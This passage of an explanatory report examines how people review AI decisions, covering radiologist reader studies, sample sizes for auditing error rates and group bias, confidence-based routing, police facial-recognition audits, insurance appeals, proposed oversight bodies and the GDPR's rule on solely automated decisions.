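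The paper's full counts, which treat each breast separately, do make it possible to calculate a catch rate. Across all conditions, second readers corrected 213 of 446 wrong first reads (48%) and reversed 68 of 1,314 right ones (5%). They were better at removing false alarms (193 of 394) than at finding cancers that the first reader had missed (20 of 52). Second readers can examine a false alarm because the first reader marked it, but they have no mark to direct them to a missed cancer.

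A regression that compares first reads that were equally right or wrong gives better evidence that radiologists were harder on the AI. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high when the first read came from the AI, mostly because second readers removed more of its false alarms. The Greek teachers, by contrast, corrected a harsh grade less when they thought an AI had given it. The radiologists had received a one-page summary of the AI's performance and common failures, and they may have learned from it what to distrust.

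The second readers' suspicion led them to dismiss 13 correctly marked cancers, all marked by the AI. Final decisions were also less accurate when the AI read first (80.8%) than when a person did (85.0%), because the AI raised more false alarms than second readers could remove. These rates wouldn't carry over to a real clinic, since the study had four second readers, no earlier scans and far more cancer than normal screening. Every second reader also saw the first reader's marks, so the study can't show whether blinding would have been better.

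A much larger trial found a similar reluctance to act on the AI's flags. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues followed 54,991 Swedish women. Two radiologists and an AI assessed each woman's mammograms, and any case that at least one of the three flagged went to a consensus discussion.

| Who flagged the scan | Flagged | Recalled after discussion | Cancers among those recalled |
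|---|---|---|---|
| AI only | 1,886 | 86 (4.6%) | 19 (22%) |
| One radiologist only | 1,858 | 263 (14.2%) | 9 (3.4%) |
| AI and one radiologist | 632 | 244 (38.6%) | 61 (25%) |
| Two radiologists, not the AI | 629 | 360 (57.2%) | 9 (2.5%) |
| All three | 484 | 400 (82.6%) | 137 (34%) |

The panels recalled women flagged by only one radiologist three times as often as women flagged only by the AI, yet recalls from the AI's lone flags found twice as many cancers. When both radiologists flagged a woman and the AI did not, 360 recalls found nine cancers. The panels perhaps should have given the AI more weight, but they may also have recalled the few AI flags that deserved it and correctly dismissed the rest, which would also produce a high share of cancers. Only the later health of the 1,800 women whose AI flags were dismissed can show which explanation is right. AuntMinnie's *Do radiologists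 trust mammography AI software?* reported that the investigators had not yet done that analysis.

### Keeping the AI's answer hidden at first

If reviewers see the AI's answer from the start, they may stop finding what it misses. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* measures this directly in a reader study. Radiologists read 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer, with and without an AI's help. Without it they flagged 318 of the 379 cancers (84%), and with it 295 (78%). Their specificity improved from 67% to 85%. The AI by itself flagged only 69% of the cancers but had a specificity of 96%, so on both measures its help moved the radiologists towards its own performance. A programme worried about needless recalls might welcome that. But the radiologists became worse at catching the cancers the AI missed, and a figure for overall accuracy would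 not show that they flagged 23 fewer cancers with its help.

*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) is a prospective study of 15,356 women in the German screening programme. Two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. Any scan that either of them or the AI flagged went to a consensus meeting, where everyone could see the AI's result. This lets the AI flag scans that both radiologists passed, without influencing their first reading.

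The programme found 115 cancers. The AI flagged ten that the radiologists did not, and it missed 13 that they flagged. The nine invasive cancers that only the AI flagged were all of a slow-growing type, while four of the 13 it missed were triple-negative, a more aggressive kind. Eight of the 13 scored 9 out of 10, just below the 10 needed for a flag, but four scored between 2 and 7, including three of the triple-negative cancers. If the radiologists had seen those four low scores first, they might have looked less carefully, although the study didn't test this.

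Finding the extra cancers took many more discussions. Consensus cases rose from 1,403 to 2,264, about 86 more for each additional cancer, and recalls rose from 689 to 838. Lehnen and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the AI replaced one of the two radiologists. One radiologist and the AI would have caught about 111 of the 115 cancers, with 1,848 consensus cases, compared with 105 cancers for two radiologists. The difference in cancers could be due to chance. The study counts only cancers that the process found, so nobody knows how many the consensus meetings dismissed, and two radiologists plus the AI have a perfect record by definition.

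Review can also work well when reviewers can see the AI's answer. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a systematic review, distinguishes programmes that use AI as an independent reader, to decide how many people read a scan, or only to mark the image. The Swedish MASAI trial, which randomly assigned women to AI-supported or standard screening, combined the last two uses. The AI sent lower-risk scans to one radiologist and high-risk scans to two, and the radiologists could see its marks. Diagnostic Imaging (2026) reports that among the trial's 105,915 women, fewer cancers appeared between screenings in the AI-supported group, which is the most important measure of what screening misses. But MASAI compared this combination only with ordinary double reading. It had no group of radiologists who used the same AI but recorded their own judgement first, so it doesn't show whether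 they would have found still more cancers.

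## What can reviewers find in many decisions that one case does not show?

Reviewers who compare many decisions can find unequal treatment of groups, drift over time or a badly placed threshold, none of which shows in a single case. They need a random sample, judgements that people make without seeing the AI's answer, and more cases than most organisations expect. Complaints and appeals also help, but they leave out some kinds of error entirely.

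### Sorting the same 200 errors

In the running example, an AI makes 10,000 decisions and 200 are wrong. Suppose these are loan decisions, and someone who knows every right answer sorts them by date and by the applicant's age:

| | Decisions | Wrong | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 55, January to June | 4,000 | 40 | 1.0% |
| Under 55, July to December | 4,000 | 60 | 1.5% |
| 55 and over, January to June | 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
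| 55 and over, July to December | 1,000 | 70 | 7.0% |
| Total | 10,000 | 200 | 2.0% |

Older applicants get a wrong decision four times as often as younger ones (5% against 1.25%), and the error rate for all applicants rose from 1.4% to 2.6% during the year. As with DWP's older claimants, reviewers could not see either pattern in a single file. They would also miss both if they looked only at the overall error rate of 2%, which might look acceptable.

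Reviewers can find a badly placed threshold by sorting decisions by score and comparing error rates. Suppose a lender refuses everyone who scores below 60. Each refusal of an applicant who scored 58 looks defensible on its own. But if 2% of refusals below 50 are wrong and 30% of those between 50 and 60 are, the lender has probably set the threshold too high.

### Drawing and judging the sample

In practice nobody knows the right answer in every case, so the organisation has to estimate from a sample. It picks cases at random from a complete list of decisions, including both approvals and refusals. Reviewers then judge each case from the file, without seeing the AI's answer or anything that reveals it, such as a refusal letter. Otherwise automation bias will make the AI seem more accurate than it is.

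Next, someone compares the reviewers' answers with the AI's. A disagreement doesn't always mean that the AI was wrong. Take reviewers who catch 60% of wrong decisions and dispute 10% of right ones. If the AI is wrong in 2% of one group's cases and 4% of another's, the reviewers will disagree with it at rates of

$$0.6 \times 2\% + 0.1 \times 98\% = 11\% \quad \text{and} \quad 0.6 \times 4\% + 0.1 \times 96\% = 12\%$$

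When reviewers make more mistakes than the AI, they can disagree with it almost equally often about two groups of people, even if the AI makes twice as many errors about one group. More experienced people should therefore re-examine every disagreement, preferably with new information. They should also re-examine some cases where the reviewer and the AI agreed, since both can make the same mistake.

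After that, the organisation breaks the confirmed errors down by group, and repeats the whole exercise at regular intervals with the same instructions.

### How many cases?

If 1% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of $n$ cases includes at least one error with probability $1 - 0.99^n$. For a 95% chance,

$$n \geq \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1$$

which means 299 cases. If reviewers catch only half of the errors they see, each case has a 0.5% chance of revealing one, and the number rises to 598. A sample of 299 without a single error doesn't mean that the system makes none. Even with perfect reviewers, it is only fairly strong evidence that the error rate is below 1%, and a rate just below 1% would still produce almost 100 errors in 10,000 decisions.

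Comparing two groups takes many more cases. To tell an error rate $p_1$ from an error rate $p_2$, the sample from each group should be about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \left[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the risk of announcing a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For error rates of 2% and 4%, reviewers need roughly 1,140 cases in each group. With 299 in each, the chance of detecting the difference is only about 30%. If reviewers miss half the errors in both groups, the rates they see drop to 1% and 2%, and they need about 2,320 cases in each group to tell them apart. Wider gaps take far fewer cases, and 100 per group are about enough to tell 1% from 10%.

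Small groups add to the work of a review. Older people make up a fifth of the applicants in the example, so a simple random sample would need 5,700 cases to include 1,140 of them. Drawing 1,140 at random from each age group takes 2,280 cases, or 380 hours at ten minutes a case. The organisation then has to weight the results by each group's size before it can state an overall error rate.

### Confident mistakes

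An organisation can send reviewers the cases in which the AI is least confident, instead of a random sample. This may be a good use of their time, but it's a poor way to measure how often the AI is wrong, because the reviewers never see its confident mistakes.

*Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) shows how much depends on the details of a model's setup. Yorke had GPT-4o, an older OpenAI language model, assign one of 21 topics to each of 1,200 questions that members of parliament had asked the British prime minister, and compared its labels with those of human coders. Eight versions of the setup, which differed in details such as the wording of the instructions, each agreed with the coders on 68% to 70% of the questions. Yorke then applied a hypothetical rule that sends a label to a human if its confidence score is below 0.99.

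| Setup | Labels sent to a human | Agreement with coders among the rest | Share of disagreements that no reviewer would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 36.0% | 83.6% | About a third |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | 0.9% | 68.7% | About 98% |

(The last column is a calculation from Yorke's figures.)

Across the eight setups, the rule flagged between 0.9% and 41.0% of labels. So few were flagged with the step-by-step version that managers might conclude the AI was nearly always right, even though the AI disagreed with the coders on almost a third of the questions.

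Part of this may come from how Yorke obtained the score. When the model writes out its reasoning first, the procedure may read the score from a point in the text before the model has settled on a label, so the score may not measure confidence in the label. An organisation could make the same mistake without noticing, but the result doesn't show that reasoning makes models overconfident. The study also covers only one model and one task. Because no human reviewed the flagged labels, it can't show how many mistakes the rule would have corrected.

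Sending reviewers the cases on which several versions of an AI disagree has a similar weakness. Yorke's eight setups gave the same label to 908 questions, and that label differed from the coders' label on 191 of them (21%). Reviewers who saw only the questions on which the setups disagreed would have missed all 191. Leaving out those disputed questions raised the default setup's measured accuracy from 69.6% to 79.0%, although no labels changed.

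The breakdown by topic showed a problem that was not visible in the overall figure. The coders had put 60 questions in the sample under Public Lands, and across the eight setups, 92% of the model's labels for those questions differed from the coders'. Most of the differing labels were International Affairs or Government Operations. The model and the coders may have understood the topic differently, but anyone who used the model to count questions on public lands would still get far too few.

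An organisation can use confidence scores to decide where reviewers spend most of their time and still send them a random sample of high-confidence cases. DWP did something similar when it referred some low-risk benefit requests at random.

### Drift or chance?

Suppose reviewers check 300 random cases every month and 2% of the AI's decisions are wrong. They will find an average of six errors a month if they catch them all, but by chance the count will be anywhere from two to eleven in about 96% of months. If the error rate doubles to 4%, the average rises to twelve, but only slightly more than half of the months will have more than eleven errors. One month's sample can therefore easily miss a doubling. Four months of samples before the change and four after it give 1,200 cases on each side, which is enough to compare 2% with 4%.

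A real rise in disagreements may come from stricter reviewers rather than from the AI. To check this, the organisation can slip some old cases into a new batch and see whether reviewers judge them as before. It can also resubmit a fixed set of old inputs to the AI every month. If the AI's answers change, someone has altered the model or its setup, or it has kept learning. If they stay the same while the AI's accuracy on new cases falls, the cases have probably changed.

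Small changes in the answers are normal for a language model. When Yorke ran the default setup five times with identical settings, pairs of runs disagreed on an average of 2.78% of labels, or about 33 of the 1,200 questions. Over the five runs, 65 questions changed label at least once. A monthly check suggests drift only if it finds more change than this.

Yorke made the repeat runs about five months after the main experiment, using a general model name that didn't fix the exact version. The differences between setups could therefore be partly due to a change in model version. An organisation that rents its AI as an online service has the same problem unless it records which version made each decision.

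### False matches in police searches

Auditors without access to a model's internals can find a systematic fault if they have enough inputs with known answers. British police use Cognitec's facial-recognition algorithm to compare a suspect's photograph with about 19 million custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory tested the algorithm for the Home Office, the government department responsible for policing (*Facial Recognition Technologies*, 2025).

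The laboratory used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors, extras and police cadets. Its database held about 180,000 custody images, with equal numbers from six combinations of ethnicity and sex. In 3,513 searches, the database contained another picture of the same person, and the algorithm ranked that picture first in all but three. In 3,914 other searches, the person wasn't in the database, so any match was false.

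Police can set a threshold for how similar two faces must be before the system returns a match. The laboratory compared several settings:

| Threshold | Right person found | False matches, everyone | Black women | Black men | White women | White men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 9.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
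| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 38.5% | 6.2% | 3.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 71.6% | 26.8% | 14.9% | 8.4% |

An officer who receives a match sees two similar faces. The officer can't tell from that pair that, at a threshold of 0.80, a search for a Black woman produces a false match far more often than a search for a white woman, or that a threshold of 0.85 would have removed most false matches for everyone. The person at risk is usually someone in the database, who may become a suspect by mistake and will often belong to the same group as the person in the submitted photograph.

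Wilding and Boffey, in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, report that at certain settings the facial recognition system produces false positives for Black women almost 100 times as often as for white women. This ratio is uncertain. At a setting of 0.80, the laboratory gives a rate of 0.1% for white women with an equally large margin of error, which is what a single false match would produce. The 9.9% rate for Black women comes from only 60 people, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 5% to 15%. But the difference between white people and the other two ethnic groups is too large to be chance (p < 0.001).

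The test photographs were mostly clear, unlike many CCTV stills, and the real database is about 100 times as large as the test database, which gives more chances of a false match at the same threshold. The laboratory tested only the algorithm, not the officers who check its results. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), a trained operator and then an investigating officer assess each potential match, as they did before the audit. Police make around 25,000 searches a month, but the published evidence of unequal false matches comes from tests with known answers, not from those officers' and operators' checks.

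As Wilding and Boffey describe, police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and raised the threshold, but lowered it again after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. The share of searches that returned a potential match had fallen from 56% to 14%. We can't work out from this drop how many useful leads the police lost, because some of the missing matches would have been false. Reviewers could have estimated the number by following up a random sample of the searches that lost their match at the higher threshold, to see which had pointed to the right person. The Home Office has since bought a different algorithm, which it says police can use at settings with no significant difference between groups.

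### A 1% sample

Police forces in England and Wales are supposed to audit 1% of their facial-recognition records. LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns* reports that inspectors found most weren't doing this properly. Two forces had audited the correct number and ten had audited more. Seven had not appointed an auditor, two had auditors who couldn't access the database, and 22 had sent an incomplete return or none.

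A fixed percentage is also a poor way to choose a sample size. Biometric Update's *UK police don't know how much retrospective facial recognition helps* puts the national total at more than 300,000 search requests a year, with fewer than 1,000 from some forces. If each force audited 1% of its requests, a force with 1,000 would check ten records. If 1% of its searches contained a mistake, the audit would have about a 10% chance of including one. A force with 25,000 requests would audit 250 and have a 92% chance. If the forces pooled their audits, they would have about 3,000 records a year, enough to distinguish a 2% error rate from a 4% one in two groups of equal size. The audits would help only if somebody checked whether the matches were right, as well as whether the officer had a proper reason to search.

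The inspectors could not tell for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. Forces often lacked the records to show how effectively they used the technology, and investigators didn't always look for other evidence before they acted on a match.

### What outputs can conceal

The laboratory knew who was in each photograph, an advantage that auditors of other systems may lack. Someone who tests a lender's AI often has to alter files instead, and can easily change the wrong fact. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), tests that changed explicit gender words often suggested little or no bias in language models that scored credit applications, while a method that altered the models' internal activity found a lot of bias. Another test from outside the models, this time using typically male and female names, then revealed the bias that the first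 tests had missed.

A model's owner may also try to hide unfairness from an auditor, and *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) presents a method that accounts for this. Real decisions are harder to disguise than test files if the auditor picks them at random from the complete list.

### What appeals show

People who challenge decisions do some of the reviewers' work, and they often know facts missing from the file. The clearest figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers cover older and disabled Americans and can require approval before treatment. These figures include all refusals, whether or not an AI was involved. In 2024 the insurers refused 4.1 million requests, according to KFF's *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024*. People appealed 11.5% of the refusals, and 80.7% of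 those appeals succeeded at least in part.

Roughly 380,000 appeals succeeded, which is 9% of all refusals. The error rate was therefore about 9% if every unchallenged refusal was right, and 81% if unchallenged refusals were wrong as often as challenged ones. We can't tell from the appeals where in that range the actual rate falls, so it would be wrong to conclude that about 80% of the refusals were mistakes.

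A random sample of decisions can show how often they are wrong. For *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) sampled 250 refusals of prior approval from one week in June 2019. Coding experts reviewed every case file, and physicians examined medical records for some of them. HHS OIG found that 13% of the refused requests met Medicare's coverage rules. People appealed against 7.5% of refusals that year, and KFF describes the success rate of appeals between 2019 and 2021 as similar to the 83.2% in 2022. On these figures, appeals overturned about 6% of all refusals, so they corrected at most about half of the wrong ones. The success rate among appeals was more than six times the error rate among all refusals.

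The comparison is rough. The sample came from 15 of the largest insurers, and with 250 cases the 13% could easily be off by four points. An insurer may also reverse a refusal because the doctor sent a missing document, so the first decision may have been reasonable given the information available at the time.

A high reversal rate shows a problem in the contested cases, either with the decisions or with the information behind them. Reviewers can sort the reversed cases by treatment, region or stated reason and look for clusters. If hundreds of reversals concern the same scan, reviewers have good reason to draw a random sample of refusals for that scan.

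Comparing groups by their successful appeals is unreliable because some people who were wrongly refused never appeal. Suppose an AI wrongly refuses 200 people in each of two groups, and 20% appeal successfully in the first group but only 5% in the second. The organisation will see 40 reversals in the first group and ten in the second, and may think the AI treats the second group better, when people in that group may have had less time or help to appeal. The number of appeals can also rise without any drift in the decisions. Between 2019 and 2024, the share of Medicare Advantage refusals that people challenged rose from 7.5% to 11.5%, while the success rate hardly changed. Nobody appeals against a mistake in their favour, so appeals can't reveal loans the AI should have refused or fraudulent claims it approved.

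### When nobody agrees on the right answer

All of these methods compare decisions with a right answer, and for many decisions there may not be one. Yorke describes an MP's question that asked for support for women facing violence from their partners and mentioned a refuge running out of money. The coders filed it under Law and Crime. Five of the AI setups agreed and three chose Social Welfare, which also seems reasonable. In such cases, the organisation can report how often qualified people disagree with each other as well as with the AI. If two reviewers disagree in 15% of cases, an AI that disagrees with each of them in 15% may be no worse than a third reviewer.

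Fairness has a similar problem, because it has several definitions that can't all hold at once (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025, *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*). Take a fraud model that catches 80% of fraudulent requests and wrongly refers 5% of honest ones in each of two groups of 10,000 people. If 10% of requests in the first group are fraudulent and 5% in the second, the model makes 1,250 referrals in the first group, of which 64% are right, and 875 in the second, of which 46% are right. Honest people run the same risk of being referred in both groups, but a referral is less likely to be right in the second. A sample of decisions can supply both measures to the people who have to decide which matters more, but it can't settle that choice.

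The objection is most serious if the reviewers share the AI's prejudice. Suppose the AI wrongly refuses 2% of one group and 4% of another, and reviewers catch 60% of the first group's errors but only 30% of the second's. They will find errors in 1.2% of cases in each group, so the results will not show the inequality. A larger sample would only make the wrong answer look more certain. DWP's fairness assessment had this weakness because DWP used its own employees' decisions as the standard.

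Organisations can partly avoid this problem by checking decisions against answers that don't depend on the reviewers' opinions. The police audit used people whose identities were already known. A lender can check which customers repaid, and can lend to a few randomly chosen rejected applicants to see whether they repay. Reviewers can also judge files with names and other signs of group membership removed. This limits the effect of their prejudice but doesn't correct a file that is already biased, for example because it records more frequent past investigations.

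## Which review structures have been proposed, and which does the law require?

Most of the proposed structures are for reviewing whole systems, and few let reviewers block a system. Laws on human review mostly concern single decisions. They require that a person be able to review certain decisions or, in one case, that two people review them, but none of the laws covered here specifies how many mistakes reviewers must catch.

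The five proposals compare as follows:

| Structure | Who sits | Who chooses them | What they see | What they judge | Can they bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Institutionalised distrust | Case reviewers, with auditors and appeal bodies above them | Varies, but auditors should rotate | Cases, system logs, results of tests on reviewers | Cases and systems | Case reviewers and appeal bodies can change decisions |
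| Justification before use | The public or an elected body | Voters, if the body is elected | An agency's written report | Systems | Yes, by refusing approval |
| AI ethics board | Usually 10 to 20 people | The company at first, later often the board itself | What the company shares | Mostly systems | Only if a contract says so |
| Modular Oversight Methodology | Paid online workers | Developers and other stakeholders | Inputs and outputs | Systems, through their outputs | No |
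| Democracy-in-the-loop | A panel of citizens | Organisers, ideally by a representative draw | Outputs, sources and some design choices | Systems | In theory, but not in the trials so far |

### Built-in distrust

Reviewers can fail because they lack the skill to spot a mistake or because they have a reason to let it pass. An official may want to clear a queue, and an auditor paid by the developer may want to be hired again. A proposal called institutionalised distrust offers six principles for dealing with both problems. It builds on the work of the sociologist Piotr Sztompka, who argued that people can trust democratic governments partly because elections, courts and the separation of powers are built on the assumption that officials might not deserve trust.

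The principles apply both to people who can change a decision while someone is making it, such as a doctor using a diagnostic AI, and to people who can only correct it later, such as auditors and appeal panels.

- **Justification:** whoever appoints overseers has to show that they are competent, ideally with test results. The doctor has to know medicine, while the hospital's auditor may need statistics more.
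- **Limited terms:** auditors rotate, so that they depend less on any one client.
- **Collective decisions:** several people decide together, in case one of them has bad motives.
- **Limited powers:** several oversight bodies with comparable skills check one another, so that none of them becomes the only authority.
- **Accountability:** people can complain, appeal or go to court, and negligent overseers may have to pay damages.
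- **Transparency:** organisations publish whether a person really took part in a decision, whether that person relied on another AI, and how well overseers did in tests.

Limited terms help prevent capture, in which overseers start to serve the organisation they are supposed to check. The EU's AI Act lets some developers choose their own auditors, which gives those auditors a commercial incentive to be lenient. Rotation weakens that incentive, but it also removes people once they have learned the job. If an auditor needs a year to understand a hospital's systems, a two-year term leaves one useful year and a six-year term leaves five. The proposal therefore combines rotation with a minimum level of competence. Staggered terms would also help, because experienced auditors could train new ones.

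The argument for collective decisions is the same as for juries, since it is harder to corrupt twelve people than one. But the protection depends on the voting rule. Suppose that one reviewer in 20 would approve anything, because of a bribe or a quota. If either of two reviewers can stop a decision, both must be compromised before a bad decision gets through for this reason, which happens 0.25% of the time. If both have to object, one compromised reviewer is enough, and the figure is

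$$1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$$

A single reviewer would be compromised only 5% of the time, so under that rule adding a second person nearly doubles the risk.

Groups can also make better decisions when their members have different experience, but the earlier experiments on discussion show that this isn't guaranteed. The proposal's main weakness is its uncertain effect on overseers' skill. All six principles should improve overseers' incentives, but limited terms may reduce their skill. Nobody has yet tested whether an organisation that adopts all six principles catches more errors.

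### Proof before use

Green would put the burden of proof on the agency that wants to use an algorithm. Before adopting one for an important decision, the agency would have to write a report showing that the algorithm is appropriate and that any human oversight works. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the report.

The first part of the report considers whether to use an algorithm at all. Some uses would be off limits however accurate the system is, and Green gives facial recognition and predictive policing as examples that many scholars want to ban. For the rest, the answer depends on how far the algorithm has proved reliable and how much the decision requires discretion, meaning judgement about circumstances that no rule could list in advance:

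| | Little need for discretion | Great need for discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit | People decide alone |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | The algorithm decides, wholly or mostly | People decide, with the algorithm's help only if research shows a benefit |

An agency that plans to have people work with an algorithm has to test them together. Green suggests starting with laypeople in online experiments, which are quick and cheap, then testing the staff who would do the job. The agency would assume that oversight doesn't work until the tests show otherwise. It would also need a plan to monitor staff after adopting the algorithm, for example by checking whether they override it more often for one racial group than another.

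Governments could seek public approval through existing procedures. In Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the council's permission to use surveillance technology, and the council discusses their reports at an open meeting. State and federal agencies could publish a proposal, take comments and explain how they responded, as they already do for new regulations. Courts often check whether an agency took the comments seriously.

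The best argument for this approach is that it makes the agency's leaders responsible. If they adopt a system without evidence that staff can catch its mistakes, they can't fairly blame staff for missing them. Green wrote in 2022 that no existing policy required agencies to test people and algorithms together before use.

A realistic test takes a lot of work, though. To measure a catch rate of about 60% to within 10 percentage points, reviewers have to judge about

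$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.6 \times 0.4}{0.1^2} \approx 92.2$$

or 93 wrong decisions. If 2% of decisions are wrong, as in the running example, the test needs 4,650 cases, which take 775 hours at ten minutes each. The agency could save time by making half of the cases wrong. But reviewers probably catch more errors when errors are common, so the result would look better than their performance at work. It is also easier to agree on a benchmark for safety than for fairness, and a report full of test results could make a disputed choice between definitions of fairness look like a technical finding.

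Elected councillors may not have the skill to question such a report, and they may approve a poor system because it saves money. Secrecy is another difficulty, as with DWP's fraud model. But DWP could publish how many seeded errors its employees caught, since a fraudster would learn little about the model from that number.

### Boards with outside members

*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) describes the choices a company faces when it sets up a review body. The paper covers companies that develop advanced AI, such as OpenAI and Google, but a hospital or insurer setting up a board would face most of the same choices.

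An internal board consists of employees. They know how the company works and can get information easily, but managers can dissolve the board or punish its members for unwelcome advice. An external board is a separate legal body that has a contract with the company. It is more independent and its decisions can be legally binding, but it may have to wait longer for information.

Independence also depends on appointments. The company's directors can choose the first members or leave the choice to a formation committee. Schuett and colleagues think a committee is often better because choosing members takes time and expertise. If the review board then picks its own new members, the company can't gradually change the review board's direction. Members of Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews decisions about posts on Facebook and Instagram, serve three-year terms that can be renewed twice. Schuett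 and colleagues would allow a company to remove a member only by a special majority and for a serious reason, never because of how the member decided a case.

Voting rules can determine what a board is able to do. On a board of ten, a majority of all members is six votes, but if seven attend and the rule counts only those present, four votes are enough. Schuett and colleagues warn that a high threshold can bias a board towards inaction. When the rule counts all members, absences make inaction more likely, which helps the company if a system goes ahead unless the board objects, but delays the launch if the company needs the board's approval.

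Boards also need enough time. Axon, which makes police equipment, had an ethics board of 11 members with two official meetings a year. If every meeting had lasted eight hours, the members would have had a combined 176 hours a year. Checking the sample described earlier, which is large enough to distinguish a 2% error rate in one group from a 4% rate in another, takes 380 hours. A part-time board therefore can't do such a check itself, but it could have staff or an outside firm do it and then question the results.

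A board can raise problems that no case reviewer could address, such as pressure to launch too early. It can also take reports from whistleblowers, so an employee who suspects a systematic fault can go to someone other than their manager. Schuett and colleagues think this could be valuable, though a badly run scheme could make things worse.

The main objection is that most boards can only advise. When Schuett and colleagues wrote, Meta's board was the only one whose decisions were binding, and even a binding contract can't force a company to comply, since the worst legal consequence of breaking it is having to pay. A board without such a contract can publish its objections, or its members can resign in protest. Schuett and colleagues expect few companies to accept a strong external board, because it would limit their power. A weak board may also do harm if other teams assess risks less carefully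 because they expect the board to do it, much as people in the control-room experiment checked less when they had a partner.

### A paid crowd

Developers can also ask ordinary people what they think of a system's behaviour. Kyriakou and Otterbacher's *Modular oversight methodology* proposes recruiting a varied group through websites that pay people for small tasks. The workers need to see only the system's inputs and outputs, so the method suits systems whose internals are secret.

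This review structure has five phases. In the first, the developers and other stakeholders agree on the ethical and legal standards, the budget, the task and the kinds of people to recruit as workers. They then recruit these workers, who inspect the system's behaviour. After that, the developers and stakeholders review the workers' observations and decide what to do.

Suppose a company is considering buying a service that writes short descriptions of people in photographs, to help it choose between job candidates. Crowd workers might compare its descriptions of people with lighter and darker skin and report more stereotypes in those of darker-skinned people. The company could then reject the service or work around the problem. It could repeat the exercise during development and after launch, when the system may have drifted. For a specialised system, such as a medical one, it could add doctors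 to the crowd.

The method's strength is that different people notice different faults. Kyriakou and Otterbacher cite research in which people who had attended a bail hearing were less likely to think it fair to use a defendant's juvenile record in bail decisions. A team of engineers might include no one with that experience. Crowds are also quick to recruit, although the websites used to recruit them have few workers from some regions and may not record facts such as their income.

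But the developers keep control of almost everything, including who sits, what they see and what happens next. They can also go back and recruit more workers if they consider the observations insufficient. This may be sensible when a group is missing, but it lets a developer repeat the exercise until the result is convenient. If each round has a 20% chance of wrongly clearing a biased system, and the rounds are independent, the chance that at least one of three rounds clears it is

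$$1 - 0.8^3 = 48.8\%$$

Developers could prevent this by fixing the number of rounds in advance and publishing all of them. Kyriakou and Otterbacher describe their method as a conceptual framework and have not tested how well it works. A crowd is also unlikely to find errors that depend on a case file, such as a misread payslip, unless the developers show workers the file.

### Citizens who question the system

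*From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes "democracy-in-the-loop", in which a panel of citizens would discuss an AI system, challenge its assumptions and ask for changes while they use it. Crowd workers, by contrast, normally answer separately and have no say in the outcome. The paper develops the idea for AI that helps citizens' assemblies with their work, not for AI that decides individual cases.

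The central technique is to deliberately slow people down with obstacles that Ohren and colleagues call "meaningful frictions". They tried these in four workshops in 2024, with about 30 people in Brussels, 12 in Madrid, 16 in Kraków and 12 in Dublin. The participants discussed how the EU should help workers as AI changes the labour market, and used a chatbot based on GPT-4 as their source of expertise.

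Participants had to agree on each question as a group, and a facilitator typed it into the chatbot. This led them to discuss what they wanted to know and how the wording might affect the answer. They could also see the 30 academic, policy and news sources the chatbot drew on and choose between them. Participants in Kraków distrusted government sources, while those in Madrid were more wary of the news media. A quiz sorted each person into one of eight types, such as "technology skeptic", and the chatbot adjusted its answers accordingly. Participants could see this profiling, which online services usually hide, and many objected that the types were crude and divisive.

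Ohren and colleagues report that participants became more curious and critical, and treated the chatbot's answers as something to argue with. Their evidence comes from field notes and interviews with the facilitators. All four workshops used frictions, so there was no comparison group without them. Local partners recruited the participants, who included policymakers and technology workers. The study didn't measure whether anyone caught more of the chatbot's mistakes.

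The panels also had no formal power. Participants could question the system's design but couldn't change all of it, and Ohren and colleagues acknowledge that whoever designs the frictions can use them to manipulate people. The process is slow and needs skilled facilitators, so it would be a poor way to check 10,000 loan decisions. It might suit a question that can't be answered by sampling decisions, such as how many wrongful referrals of honest people are acceptable for each fraud a model finds. Experts have no special authority on that question, and the people harmed by the mistakes have a good claim to be consulted.

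### Europe's rule on solely automated decisions

The oldest of the European duties is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. This right has exceptions, such as when the person consents, but someone who has consented can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the decision.

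The word "solely" might let an organisation avoid the rule by having an employee approve whatever the system recommends. European data protection authorities have tried to prevent this with guidance that human involvement must be more than a "token gesture", and that the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision. The EU's Court of Justice went further in a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency, ruling that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on the score. An organisation therefore can't always avoid Article 22 by having a person make the final decision.

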